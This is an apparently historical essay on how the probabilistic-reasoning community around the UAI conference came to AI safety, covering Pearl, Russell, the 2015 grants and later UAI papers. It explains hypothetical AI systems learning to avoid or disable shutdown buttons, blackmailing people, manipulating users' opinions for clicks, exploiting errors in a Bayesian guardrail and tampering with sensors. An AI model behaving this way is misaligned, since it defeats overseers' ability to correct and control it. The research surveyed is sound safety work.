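Pearl fears AGI because of how he thinks it would learn. A baby finds out which toys make a noise by playing with them, and it is restless until it feels in control. A machine would need the same curiosity to discover causes for itself instead of taking them from the Internet. But people are part of its environment and don't do what it expects, so it will experiment on them and try to control them, perhaps by blackmail.

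Harris brought up Stuart Russell's proposal for a machine that stays uncertain about what people want and keeps trying to find out. Pearl called it "a nice frame" but saw nothing to stop the new species from bypassing it. He also said that nobody could justify putting the danger at 20% or 5%, because there was no instrument for predicting whether people could keep control. Pearl had brought probability back into AI, and he could still believe in it while thinking these particular numbers were worthless.

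Pearl's argument is weakest where it moves from curiosity to a desire for control. In his test of the automated scientist, a person supplies the experiments and the machine interprets them, so the machine could learn about causes without choosing whom to experiment on. Pearl would answer that such a machine lacks the autonomy he requires of AGI, and he may be right, but then the danger comes from autonomy rather than from causal reasoning. The lack of an impediment to an outcome also does not make it likely. His argument is a good reason not to assume that AGI will be safe, but it leaves open how probable a takeover is.

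### Darwiche, Lawrence and Ng

Other researchers from the same tradition also objected publicly. Adnan Darwiche, Pearl's colleague at UCLA and an expert on exact calculation in Bayesian networks, published *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* in 2018, and leaned towards "animal-like" as the description of what AI had achieved. He argued that neural networks had shown that many tasks, such as recognising objects, need only a well-fitted function from inputs to outputs. An eagle sees superbly but can't build a telescope, and Darwiche thought machines would need models of the world to build one.

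The machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence, known for his work on Gaussian processes (a probabilistic method for learning functions), criticised Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2016. He has since compared artificial general intelligence to an "artificial general vehicle". No vehicle is best for every journey, and he thinks intelligence likewise depends on the task and the setting. This is a fair objection to ranking all minds on one scale, but Good's argument requires only a machine that is better than people at the single task of designing machines.

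Andrew Ng, a former student of Jordan's who had served on the AAAI panel, said in 2015 that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars.

| Objection | What it is about |
|---|---|
| Jordan: nobody understands intelligence well enough to copy it | Timing |
| Jordan: intelligence belongs to societies and markets as well as to individuals | Concepts |
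| Jordan: large systems are harming people now | Priorities |
| Pearl: larger language models will not lead to AGI | Timing |
| Darwiche: fitting functions is not human-level intelligence | Concepts, and timing by implication |
| Lawrence: there is no such thing as general intelligence | Concepts |
| Ng: the danger is too remote to work on | Timing, as a reason for priorities |

The objections about timing have held up worst. Language models write programs and proofs, which the eagle in Darwiche's example could not do. Progress can't refute the conceptual objections in the same way, but they are less reassuring than they seem, because a machine can do harm without meeting anybody's definition of general intelligence.

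Ng's comparison to overpopulation on Mars would be a poor guide even if he were right about the timing. Mars would take generations to fill, and the settlers would see the problem coming. Good had described a process that might leave no time to respond, so safety work would have to be finished before the problem appeared.

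## Stuart Russell's move into AI safety

In the conference slides *Provably Beneficial AI* (2017), Stuart Russell answered Andrew Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars by comparing AI research to spending billions on moving humanity to Mars "with no plan for what to breathe".

Russell came from the same tradition as Jordan and Pearl. He published at UAI, taught at Jordan's university and co-wrote the standard AI textbook. In his fifties, he made the control of advanced AI his main subject.

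### From logic to probability

When Russell arrived at Stanford in 1982, the people building expert systems argued that nobody could use probability. Eric Horvitz and David Heckerman, then graduate students, had read Pearl and disagreed. In *Defining Intelligence* (2017), Russell recalled that by the time Pearl's book came out in 1988, he was fairly sure his teachers had been wrong. His later papers include *Stochastic Simulation Algorithms for Dynamic Probabilistic Networks* (online 2013), written with Keiji Kanazawa and Daphne Koller, on Bayesian networks for situations that change over time. According to O'Reilly's short biography *Stuart Russell*, he also won the Mitchell Prize, which two statistical societies award.

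Russell's first adviser at Stanford was Douglas Lenat, later of the Cyc project, who was building a program meant to become arbitrarily intelligent. Lenat didn't get tenure. Russell thinks Lenat's ideas were perhaps too ambitious for most academics, and says some of them found his papers and experiments lacking in rigour. Russell moved to an adviser who wanted theorems in every paper but shared Lenat's grand ambition.

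Russell is proudest of a definition of intelligence he developed in those years. Maximising expected utility exactly is impossible in practice, because even a trip to a conference takes over a billion small physical movements, by Russell's estimate. He therefore defined intelligence in terms of the program that does best in a given kind of environment, out of all those a given machine can run. If a self-driving car has one second to avoid a crash, a program that finds a decent manoeuvre in half a second is better than one that finds the perfect manoeuvre in ten seconds.

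This was a general theory of the kind Good and Solomonoff had wanted, and most work on Bayesian networks did not attempt one. So Russell is a third probabilist who sought a general theory and took an interest in superhuman machines.

### Twenty years with the question

*Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which Russell wrote with Peter Norvig, came out in late 1994. It presented the whole field as the design of rational agents and brought Pearl's methods to a wide audience. It also had a section called "What if we do succeed?" In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), Russell said he included it because people in AI weren't thinking much about the question, and added, "Probably it was just too far away."

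In a later set of slides, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, Russell quotes what appear to be two passages from that section. One describes a scene from a David Lodge novel in which someone asks a panel of literary theorists "What if you were right?" and none of them has considered the question. The other mentions futurists who thought that humanity's survival might matter less once humans had created a higher intelligence, and ends with "Something to think about, anyway."

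The textbook's light treatment of extinction did its authors no harm. By 2015, 1,200 universities were using the book, according to Slate Star Codex. Many AI researchers must therefore have owned a book that raised the question, although the speculative part of a long textbook is the easiest for a course to skip.

In 1994 Russell could see that controlling intelligent machines was an issue, but he didn't work on it either. He compared people to gorillas, who might wish that their ancestors had never produced humans. But unlike the gorillas, people would be designing these machines deliberately, and he had no good explanation of exactly why they would fail to control them.

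In the late 1990s, Russell ran a workshop called "The Big Picture" and came away with the impression that most people in the field were not interested in the long-term effects of major advances, according to GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014). This is only his recollection of a single workshop, but it is consistent with the AAAI panel's lack of urgency a decade later.

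The technical idea Russell had been missing came to him on the Paris Metro, probably while he held a visiting chair in Paris between 2012 and 2014. According to de Quetteville's *Will AI rule the world?*, he was listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei* and thought that if AI has a purpose, it is to improve human experience. But a machine doesn't know what makes human experience good. Russell came to think that designers should build this ignorance into the machine by making it uncertain about its objective.

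Any probabilist could have had this idea, but few did. In his 2017 slides, Russell wrote that AI researchers had "largely ignored" uncertainty about objectives, even though uncertainty had been central to the field since the early 1980s. He explains this well by pointing out that uncertainty about objectives makes no difference in a standard decision problem.

The Pathfinder patient has a 0.9 probability of mononucleosis and a 0.1 probability of Hodgkin's disease, and waiting has an expected loss of 0.03. Suppose a program has to choose between waiting and treatment without knowing whether this patient considers needless chemotherapy as bad as a 2% chance of death or a 5% chance. If the two are equally likely, the program can use the average, 3.5%. Treatment then has an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.035 = 0.0315, so waiting is slightly better. The program's uncertainty about the patient's preferences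 affects the choice only through that average.

The uncertainty matters again if the program can ask the patient. A patient who answers 2% should have treatment, with an expected loss of 0.018, and one who answers 5% should wait, with an expected loss of 0.03. If the two answers are equally likely, asking reduces the average loss from 0.03 to 0.024, a gain of 0.006, or 6,000 micromorts. Russell argued that a machine working among people gets this kind of information all the time by observing what they do.

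"Largely ignored" is a little unfair to the UAI community, since Pathfinder's designers and Boutilier had both dealt with uncertainty about people's utilities. They treated this uncertainty as a problem of getting good advice from a program, while Russell saw it as a reason for a machine to accept correction from people. His group later developed this idea into assistance games and the off-switch game.

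Russell began warning the public about the risks of AI in 2014, in an article he wrote with Stephen Hawking and two other physicists. In 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which aimed to "reorient the general thrust of AI research towards provably beneficial systems".

By then Russell held a chair, had won several prizes and had co-written the standard AI textbook. Good and Solomonoff also had little to lose, so all three cases fit the idea that career concerns kept researchers with less secure careers out of these debates.

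### Russell's reasons for his colleagues' silence

The GiveWell conversation took place a few months before the article with Hawking. Jacob Steinhardt was one of the two interviewers. Russell gave five reasons why such a large community paid so little attention to long-term risks, and GiveWell recorded them in its notes.

He began by saying that worries about advanced machines had for years been associated with science fiction and with a fringe of the AI community that usually lacked strong technical credentials. Karnofsky had similarly struggled to find credentials at the Singularity Institute, and Selman recalled that warnings from outside the field had put off the AAAI panel.

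*Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI*, a Slate Star Codex post about a meeting in early 2017, includes one speaker's story about a postdoc who worked on AI safety in secret so that his professor wouldn't find out. The postdoc then learned that the professor was doing the same. The story is second-hand and anonymous. But Russell also wrote, in a passage quoted on Slate Star Codex, that senior people who had never publicly shown concern were privately taking the issue very seriously. If so, the taboo may have lasted partly because researchers overestimated how many of their colleagues believed in it.

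The next reason was defensiveness. Russell said researchers had invested their careers in the benefits of AI and sometimes took talk of risk as an attack by people who feared technology. His 2017 slides list objections he had met, including "You're just Luddites" and a worry that mentioning risks "might be bad for funding". He answered the first by asking whether fusion researchers are Luddites when they point out the need for containment.

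Horvitz provides independent evidence of this, since he worried openly that public anxiety might slow research. Russell later said that companies avoided the subject too, because they didn't want their brands associated with the *Terminator*.

Still, Russell may have overused this explanation. In *Defining Intelligence* he said that the arguments for ignoring the problem "fail in such straightforward ways" that they seemed to come from a defensive reaction. People can make bad arguments without being defensive, and some of the arguments were better than that. Kevin Korb accepted that the risks were serious and simply expected human-level AI to take a very long time. (In fairness, Russell also said that he kept asking himself whether he was the one making a mistake.)

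Opportunity cost is better documented, because researchers have given it as their reason. Work on abstract long-term risks takes time away from current projects. Jordan thought that talk of superintelligence distracted people from systems already doing harm, and Dietterich and Horvitz pointed their colleagues to nearer-term problems. Russell's career is also evidence, since he worked mostly on other things for about twenty years after writing the textbook section, even though he called success in AI potentially the biggest event in human history.

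Russell also blamed a lack of cohesion, since no single international organisation set guidelines for ethics and good practice. This is the least convincing of the five explanations. None of the other researchers quoted so far mentioned it, and AAAI, the closest thing to such a body, had already considered the matter. Russell summarised its panel's main conclusion as "the technology was too far off to be of present concern". An international body would probably have concluded the same in 2009, with more authority.

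He called the lack of a technical framework the key obstacle, because researchers had no obvious way to study the question rigorously. Steinhardt had told MIRI something similar, but he was one of the interviewers, so he isn't a fully independent source. Jordan is a better source because he had no sympathy for the subject. He described the same gap later that year when he complained that he had never seen the singularity produce ideas for algorithms.

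Russell's history also supports this. He had the question in 1994 and the standing to pursue it soon afterwards, but he changed direction only once he had an idea he could express mathematically.

Russell's five reasons leave out the obvious one that most of the sceptics gave, which is that human-level AI seemed far away. He did not deny it. He told GiveWell that the case for delay was weaker than it had been five or ten years before, which implies that it had once been reasonable. But his list is mostly about psychology and organisation, and a reader who saw only the list would underestimate how many of his colleagues sincerely believed that human-level AI was far off.

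### Puerto Rico and the open letter

Russell told GiveWell that about a dozen researchers should go on a retreat for a week or two to work out a framework. They would need a few years to publish it and get some results. Then government funders such as the National Science Foundation might pay for a full programme. He thought they were unlikely to provide money before the framework existed.

Private money came first, within a year. Jaan Tallinn paid for a three-day conference that the Future of Life Institute held in Puerto Rico in January 2015. The institute's annual report, *Making a Difference* (2016), reports 79 participants. One of them, Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward), told the meeting that there was "certainly a significant chance" of human-level AI within their lifetimes, and that such machines would not be under human control.

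Russell drafted an open letter to go with the conference and signed it first. It recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and included the statement "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". More than 8,600 people had signed by early 2016.

That wording would have been hard to object to, so the signatures are weak evidence of what the signers believed. The accompanying research agenda, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), was just as easy to accept. Much of it deals with issues such as unemployment, privacy, and liability for self-driving car crashes, so even someone who expected human-level AI to take 500 years could sign in good faith.

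The agenda also put alignment in terms that AI researchers already used. In an example from Russell and Norvig's textbook, a robot vacuum cleaner whose goal is to clean up as much dirt as possible will repeatedly dump out its dirt and clean it up again. The designers should have made a clean floor the goal. Programmers are used to bad specifications, so they can recognize this problem even if they have no interest in superintelligence.

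Russell and his co-authors justified longer-term safety research by comparing it to insurance. If a house worth $300,000 has a one in a thousand chance of burning down in a given year, the expected loss is $300 a year, and a modest premium makes sense even though the house will probably be fine. They thought few researchers would confidently call the probability of human-level AI negligible, and that this was enough to justify a modest investment in safety research. The AAAI panel had not multiplied the probability by the loss in this way, though the argument also assumes that the research would work.

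They supported it with a favourite anecdote of Russell's. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine", and less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that an eminent expert can be badly wrong, but Russell picked it for that reason, and plenty of sceptics about other technologies were right. In *Defining Intelligence* he was more careful, saying that AI would need more than one breakthrough and so was unlikely to arrive as suddenly. But even the chain reaction took five or six years to get from idea to demonstration, and he thought that much warning would not be enough to solve the problem of control.

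### Thirty-seven grants

After the conference, Elon Musk announced his $10 million donation. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes the resulting grant competition as the first explicitly intended to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety. Musk's money covered $6 million of the first round, and Open Philanthropy, a funder that had grown out of GiveWell, added $1,186,000. On 1 July, Tegmark (2015) announced about $7 million for 37 teams in *And the winners are…*. But the amounts in the institute's annual report add up to $6.7 million, and Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives a total of $6.5 million.

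By the end of March about 300 groups had applied for the money, requesting $105 million in total, roughly fifteen times what was on offer. This is what we would expect if a lack of money had been the main obstacle.

Some of the winners came from probabilistic reasoning. The table lists those whose project titles name probabilistic or Bayesian methods, and those who had published at UAI according to Russell's record and the three years of conference papers used earlier for the AAAI panel.

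| Grantee | Project | Amount | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Value alignment and moral metareasoning | $342,727 | UAI papers |
| Stefano Ermon | Robust probabilistic inference for autonomous agents | $250,000 | Project title |
| Thomas Dietterich | Anomaly detection and explanation | $200,000 | UAI paper |
| Daniel Weld | Computational ethics for probabilistic planning | $200,000 | Project title |
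| Michael Wellman | AI threats to the financial system | $200,000 | UAI papers |
| Long Ouyang | Writing programs with recursive Bayesian inference | $99,750 | Project title |
| Bart Selman | Insights from computational complexity | $24,950 | UAI papers |

These seven received about a fifth of the money. The true share is probably higher, because the count omits most years of UAI papers. In another project, researchers from outside the community planned to use one of its tools, influence diagrams, to map the ways people might build superintelligence.

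But Dietterich, Selman and Wellman had all sat on the AAAI panel, and Russell had been writing about the risks before there was any grant money. The grants can't have introduced these four to the subject, and at most paid them to spend more time on it.

Russell clearly kept working on AI safety. Selman was still involved at the end of 2018, when, according to Carnegie Council's *Control and Responsible Innovation of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he joined Russell and two other grantees on a panel about AI safety and oversight. It is harder to tell whether the rest of the grantees stayed in the field, partly because Open Philanthropy chose not to name individual projects when it reviewed the results. The clearest successes include people who were already committed to AI safety, such as Katja Grace, whose surveys of machine learning researchers came out of a project that received $49,310.

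That review, written a year and a half into the projects, is the best evidence on what the money changed. Open Philanthropy reported 43 peer-reviewed papers from the projects. Its programme officer, Daniel Dewey, who had helped run the competition, thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. He judged another nine promising and unlikely to have happened without the grants, though with low confidence. Eight other grants went to people in the effective altruism community who would probably have done similar work anyway.

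The reviewers had also become more worried about proposals that mentioned safety but continued work the researchers would have done anyway. Russell saw the lack of a technical framework as the key obstacle, yet 300 groups found something to propose in early 2015, when there was still no framework. The framework may have been less necessary than he thought, but the reviewers' worry suggests instead that many applicants relabeled their existing research.

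The grants were also a weak incentive. Many of the three-year projects received about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would expect a single graduate student to cost. The organisers told finalists that asking for less than $100,000 would improve their chances. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds, and deep learning was under-represented among the winners. The researchers closest to the coming advances had better-paid work available. Google had bought DeepMind the year before for about $500 million, roughly seventy times the total for the round of grants.

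The competition offered little money and drew many applicants, but it may have changed what only a minority of the winners worked on. It is also hard to know why so many people applied. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had come out in 2014. At about the time of the competition, DeepMind published a program that learned to play Atari video games better than people, given only the screen and the score. Russell told Quanta that if a newborn baby did this, anyone would think it was possessed. He thought that two or three missing pieces, such as the ability to plan in large abstract steps, might be all that remained before human-level AI. By 2026 AI agents were completing software jobs that took days, which requires considerable planning. An applicant in March 2015 might have been responding to the book, the Atari program or Russell's views.

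A cleaner test would be to follow the 260 or so groups that applied and got no money, but nobody seems to have done this. If most of them dropped the subject, money had probably attracted them to it. Continuing without a grant would show that a lack of money had not been what kept them away.

AI safety's respectability is even harder to separate from its funding, because the same people supplied both. Etopia News (2015) quotes Dietterich, then president of AAAI, welcoming the grants on its behalf when he had just received one. An NSF official contacted Russell partly because of the open letter, and Russell then argued for language like the letter's in one of the agency's calls for proposals. At the 2017 meeting where the audience applauded a call to break the taboo on AI safety, people also talked about the lucrative grants they had received for working on it.

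## Safety research at the Uncertainty in AI conference since 2016

In June 2016, about a year after the first grants for AI safety research, UAI included two papers by people from the safety community. Three of the five authors had ties to MIRI, and one of those three also worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The other two were at DeepMind and the Australian National University.

### Learning not to resist interruption

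In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) asked how people can interrupt a machine without changing what it learns. In an example like theirs, a robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for the more important job of carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it earns nothing. Going outside is therefore worth only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay in and sort boxes. Orseau and Armstrong also considered a worse outcome, in which the machine learns to disable the button that stops it.

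"Safely Interruptible Agents" (2016) treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour. When someone presses the interrupt button, the agent switches for a while to a different policy, or complete rule for choosing actions, such as standing still or stepping back from a cliff. An agent is safely interruptible if, even after many interruptions, it learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again.

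Whether an agent has this property depends on how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. Suppose the agent takes action a, receives reward r and arrives in situation s′. The methods then revise the estimate as follows:

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) ]

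Here α is the weight of the new experience, and γ is the discount on later rewards. The two rules differ only in the last term. Q-learning uses the value of the best next action a′, whether or not the agent takes it. Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent actually takes, which during an interruption is the action someone forced on it.

Orseau and Armstrong showed the consequence with two situations. In the first, the agent can earn a reward of 0.9 by staying or 1 by moving to the second. In the second, its best action also earns 1, but someone may force it to take an action that earns 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, earning 1 forever is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and earning 0.9 forever is worth 1.8.

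A Q-learning agent values moving to the second situation at 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 and staying at 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9, so it moves, and interruptions don't affect the comparison. If people interrupt a Sarsa agent half the time in the second situation, the forced action earns 0 and leaves at most 0.5 × 2 = 1 for later, so that situation is worth at most 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. Moving there is then worth at most 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75, which is less than the 1.8 from staying put forever. The Sarsa agent therefore learns to avoid the situation where people can interrupt it.

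In a simple repair called Safe Sarsa, the agent still obeys the interruption but updates its estimate with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced one.

The drawback is that a safely interruptible agent doesn't plan around its interruptions, so the warehouse robot will keep going out in the rain and earning 0.5 when it could have earned 0.6. The button must also sometimes fail, because an agent that people always stop in a certain situation never finds out what would have happened there. In the proofs, the agent therefore ignores some interruptions, less and less often over time. For the most general agent considered, the chance of ignoring one after t steps is 1 / log(t + 1), which is still about 7% after a million steps. With Q-learning, the chance can fall faster, to 1% or less after 10,000 visits to a situation.

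That general agent is an uncomputable relative of Hutter's AIXI that learns to act well in any deterministic computable world. Orseau and Armstrong offered it as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown. The counterexample is valid, but it depends on building the interruption into the agent. The theorem does not cover a planner that treats the button as part of the world. Orseau and Armstrong also assumed that the designers had chosen the right reward, which leaves out much of the alignment problem. They did not know whether policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly, would be easy to adapt. Developers now often train language models with such methods.

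MIRI's *new paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) welcomed the work as a new angle on corrigibility, the problem of building machines that accept correction.

### Bayesian players who can predict each other

The other paper from 2016 dealt with an old difficulty in game theory. A Bayesian can learn only about possibilities that have some weight in its prior, so when two Bayesian players meet in a repeated game, each needs a prior that gives some weight to the other's actual policy. Theorists call this a grain of truth. If both players have one, and each does what is best given its beliefs, they eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither could gain by switching policies.

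A large set of policies that works for both players is hard to find, because the best reply to the policies in a set is often outside it. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example of a set that works in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The set contains the policies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. It works because the best reply to uncertainty over these policies is also in the set.

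Tit for tat starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. If the set of policies includes it, a player who has defected as a precaution may want to try cooperating again, in case the other player is forgiving. No policy in the set does that, and adding one that does changes the best reply again. AIXI has the same problem in an extreme form, because it cannot be part of any world it considers, so two copies would each leave the other out of their priors. Other theorists had proved that certain desirable combinations of properties are impossible.

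Leike and colleagues solved the problem with a device called a reflective oracle. A program can query the oracle about whether another program will output 1 with a probability above some number p. The other program may also query the oracle, which can lead to a paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own output is more likely to be 1 or 0, and then outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer. Any definite answer would be false. But if the oracle answers at random, with equal chances, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, so neither output is more likely and the oracle's answer is not wrong.

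With such an oracle, programs can reason about each other without one being more powerful than another. The resulting set of policies contains every computable policy and the best replies of Bayesian players whose priors cover the set. An ordinary computer can approximate the oracle as closely as one likes, but nobody can tell when an answer has become reliable.

A grain of truth isn't enough for players to reach an equilibrium if they must also learn what kind of world they are in. A Bayesian who thinks an action might be disastrous may never try it, and so never discover that it is safe. Leike and colleagues proved that players using Thompson sampling explore enough to approach an equilibrium in any computable world. Such a player picks a hypothesis at random, according to its current probability, and acts as if it were true.

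The paper's abstract doesn't mention danger, and a reviewer could have accepted it purely as game theory. Orseau and Armstrong's paper is better evidence that attitudes had changed, because UAI published it even though it cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and mentions a "big red button" in its abstract. This fits Russell's view that the lack of a technical framework had been the main obstacle, but AI safety had also become respectable by then.

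### When an agent has a reason to influence something

Influence diagrams were the community's own tool for modelling decisions, and from 2019 safety researchers used them to predict what an AI system will try to control. Tom Everitt and his colleagues, who also used them to model reward tampering, wanted a general test that a designer could apply to any diagram before building the system.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) gave a first test for whether an agent would benefit from controlling a variable X. For a single decision, the test is to delete any information in the diagram that is useless to the agent, then look for a path of arrows from X to the agent's utility. This test doesn't check whether the agent can control X. A sailor, for example, would benefit from controlling the wind but has no way to do it. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*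 (2020) pointed out that the earlier criteria overstated agents' incentives and replaced them with narrower ones.

The version in Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, has a simple form. An agent with decision D and utility U can have an incentive to influence X only if the arrows lead from D to X and on to U:

D → … → X → … → U

If there is no such path, the agent has no reason to influence X, whatever the numbers in the diagram, but if there is one, the agent has a reason to do so for at least some numbers.

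Their example is a program that chooses posts for a user and earns a reward for each click. It chooses posts using a model of the user's initial opinions. The posts can change those opinions, and clicks depend on both the posts and the user's opinions after reading them.

| Variable | Path from the choice of posts? | Path to clicks? | Possible incentive to influence it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's original opinions | no | yes | no |
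| Program's model of those opinions | no | yes | no |
| User's later opinions | yes | yes | yes |

So the program may get more reward by changing people's opinions. For example, suppose a user clicks on 60% of ordinary posts. The same user would click on 40% of angry posts at first, but on 80% once those posts have changed the user's opinions. In the long run, a program rewarded for clicks does better by showing angry posts.

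Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the program for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. This removes the arrow from later opinions to the reward. Angry posts now score 40% and ordinary posts 60%, so making users angry no longer increases the reward. But the separate model's predictions must reflect the user's original opinions. If its training data come from people whom earlier posts had already made angry, the incentive to make users angry returns.

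The method can show that an incentive is possible but not how strong it is, and its results depend on the diagram having the right arrows. The program might still change people's opinions as a side effect, since its choice of posts affects them. The theorem describes an agent that makes the best possible decision for the reward in the diagram, so it doesn't address Yudkowsky's worry that training might produce a machine with some other goal.

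Even so, the older mathematics applied directly. Everitt and colleagues built on earlier work by Ross Shachter and David Heckerman, both former directors of AUAI, on the value of controlling a variable.

A safety question also led to a theorem that decision analysts would have wanted anyway. They had long had a graphical test for whether a piece of information could be useful, and they knew that it never ruled out useful information. A 1999 attempt to prove that nobody could improve the test contained an error. Everitt and colleagues gave a correct proof, and two other groups independently found the same result in 2020.

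### A Bayesian bound on harm

Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer at the Université de Montréal, brought safety research back to UAI in 2025. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined whether a separate program could block an AI system's dangerous actions when nobody knows exactly how the world works.

They compare the problem to a committee of wise people with different theories, one of whom is right. The members could average their estimates of the probability that an action will cause harm, but if the member with the true theory is in a minority, the average may be far too low. The committee could instead use the estimate of its most worried member, which is always at least as high as the true one. Since some theories fit the evidence better than others, the sensible compromise is to use the highest estimate among members whose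 theories are still plausible.

The exact rule ranks theories by their posterior probability, meaning their probability after the evidence. A theory counts as plausible if it has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The estimate of risk is then

highest P(harm | theory) among the plausible theories

Suppose there are three theories:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability that the action causes harm |
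|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.60 |

The average risk is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.08 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.6, or about 1.5%. With α = 0.05, C is too improbable to count, so the estimate is B's 2%. With α = 0.01, C counts, and the estimate rises to C's 60%. A guardrail that blocks any action with an estimated risk above 5% would allow the action under the first two estimates and block it under the third.

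Bengio and colleagues prove that this estimate is at least as high as the true risk, at every step, with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory. The true theory therefore needs a nonzero prior probability. This is the grain-of-truth requirement again, and Pei Wang had attacked Bayesian methods on this point.

The condition is also very demanding. With 1,024 equally likely theories, 95% confidence requires α to be below 0.05 / 1,024, or about 1 in 20,000. Under Solomonoff's prior, a true theory that takes 1,000 bits to write down starts with a probability of roughly 2^−1000, so α would have to be far smaller still. With α that small, almost any frightening theory would stay plausible until the evidence had practically ruled it out.

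In the experiment, an agent repeatedly chose among ten actions without knowing which of ten features made an action rewarding. There were 1,024 theories about which features mattered. If a reward exceeded a certain threshold, an explosion ended the game. This put reward and safety in conflict, as often happens in practice. The researchers ran 10,000 games of up to 25 steps for each guardrail.

At the values of α close to 0 that secure the guarantee, the guardrail prevented most explosions by rejecting almost every action, so the agent earned little. With middle values, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average risk, sometimes better and sometimes worse. When α was large, it usually underestimated the risk of the most dangerous actions. The experiment therefore doesn't show a clear advantage over averaging. Small risks also add up, so a 10% risk per step means about a 93% chance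 of an explosion within 25 steps (1 − 0.9^25).

The main difficulty is computing the posterior. In the experiment, a computer could list all the theories, but Bengio calls such problems "toy settings" in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*. With 100 yes-or-no features, there would be about 10^30 theories, and a theory of the real world has far more than 100 parts. UAI researchers had long faced the same obstacle with exact calculation in Bayesian networks.

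Bengio and colleagues hope to train a neural network to estimate the posterior, but their guarantee covers only the true posterior, and the network will make mistakes. An agent that searches for actions the guardrail will allow might learn to find those mistakes. They list this as an unsolved problem, along with turning an ordinary-language description of harm into something a program can calculate with.

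They also consider a machine that tampers with the evidence. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when the sensors record it. As long as the sensors work, both theories fit the observations equally well. A cautious guardrail keeps both, so it can still block an attempt to tamper with the sensors, provided the first theory counts tampering itself as harmful. A guardrail that kept only the best-fitting theory might have dropped the first one.

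### Systems that only answer questions

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a more radical remedy, building powerful AI systems that are not agents. A "Scientist AI" would explain and predict without pursuing goals in the world. One proposed use is to help researchers safely build even more capable systems, a task the paper describes as especially dangerous to give to agents.

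A system that answers questions can still influence people through its answers, so the proposal includes ways to avoid giving it an incentive to do so. One is to use a fixed training objective that doesn't depend on interactions with the real world. In an influence diagram, this removes the path from an answer, through its effects on the world, to the system's score. Another is to ask only counterfactual questions.

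Pathfinder was an earlier system of this general kind, since it only gave advice. But its network dealt only with lymph nodes, so nobody had to worry that it would form plans. Keeping a system non-agentic is much harder when its knowledge covers every subject, including the people who read its answers. A non-agentic system may also be hard to sell, now that companies use AI agents to do days of work with little supervision.

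In the other safety paper at UAI 2025, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) examined a precaution already common in training by reward. The developer penalises the system for departing from a trusted base policy, which for language models is a predictor of text. Cohen and colleagues warn that this can fail when the base policy is a Bayesian predictor.

As a rough calculation, if the base policy gives some bad action a probability of 1 in 1,000, the usual penalty for always choosing it is log 1,000, or about 6.9. A system will take the action if it gains more than that from it. A good Bayesian assigns some probability to anything it hasn't ruled out, so it cannot make the penalty for every bad action very large.

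### Whether the field moved

Titles give a rough measure of how much safety research UAI now publishes. ML Anthology's *UAI 2025* (2025) counts 229 papers. Going by PMLR's *Volume 286* (2025) and PMLR's *Volume 337* (2026), the proceedings for the two latest conferences, the minimum numbers are:

| Conference | Papers in total | Making AI systems safe or aligned | Closely related |
|---|---|---|---|
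| UAI 2025 | 229 | 2 | 2 |
| UAI 2026 | more than 300 | 4 | 4 |

The last column includes papers on interpreting neural networks, safe reinforcement learning, and programs that game a statistical score. Someone else might classify the papers differently. The word "alignment" in a title isn't enough to identify a safety paper, since one title from 2026 uses it for a way to combine data from medical trials. The share rose from about 0.9% to at most 1.3%, but the numbers are tiny, and two years are too few to establish a trend.

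Bengio and Michael Cohen wrote both 2025 papers in the narrower group, together with Hutter, Russell and five others. Hutter had worked on ideal agents for more than twenty years, and Russell had begun working on safety before 2015. Of the well-known authors, only Russell came from the old UAI community. If the conference had published no other safety papers, the reasonable conclusion would be that a few committed people had found a new place to publish.

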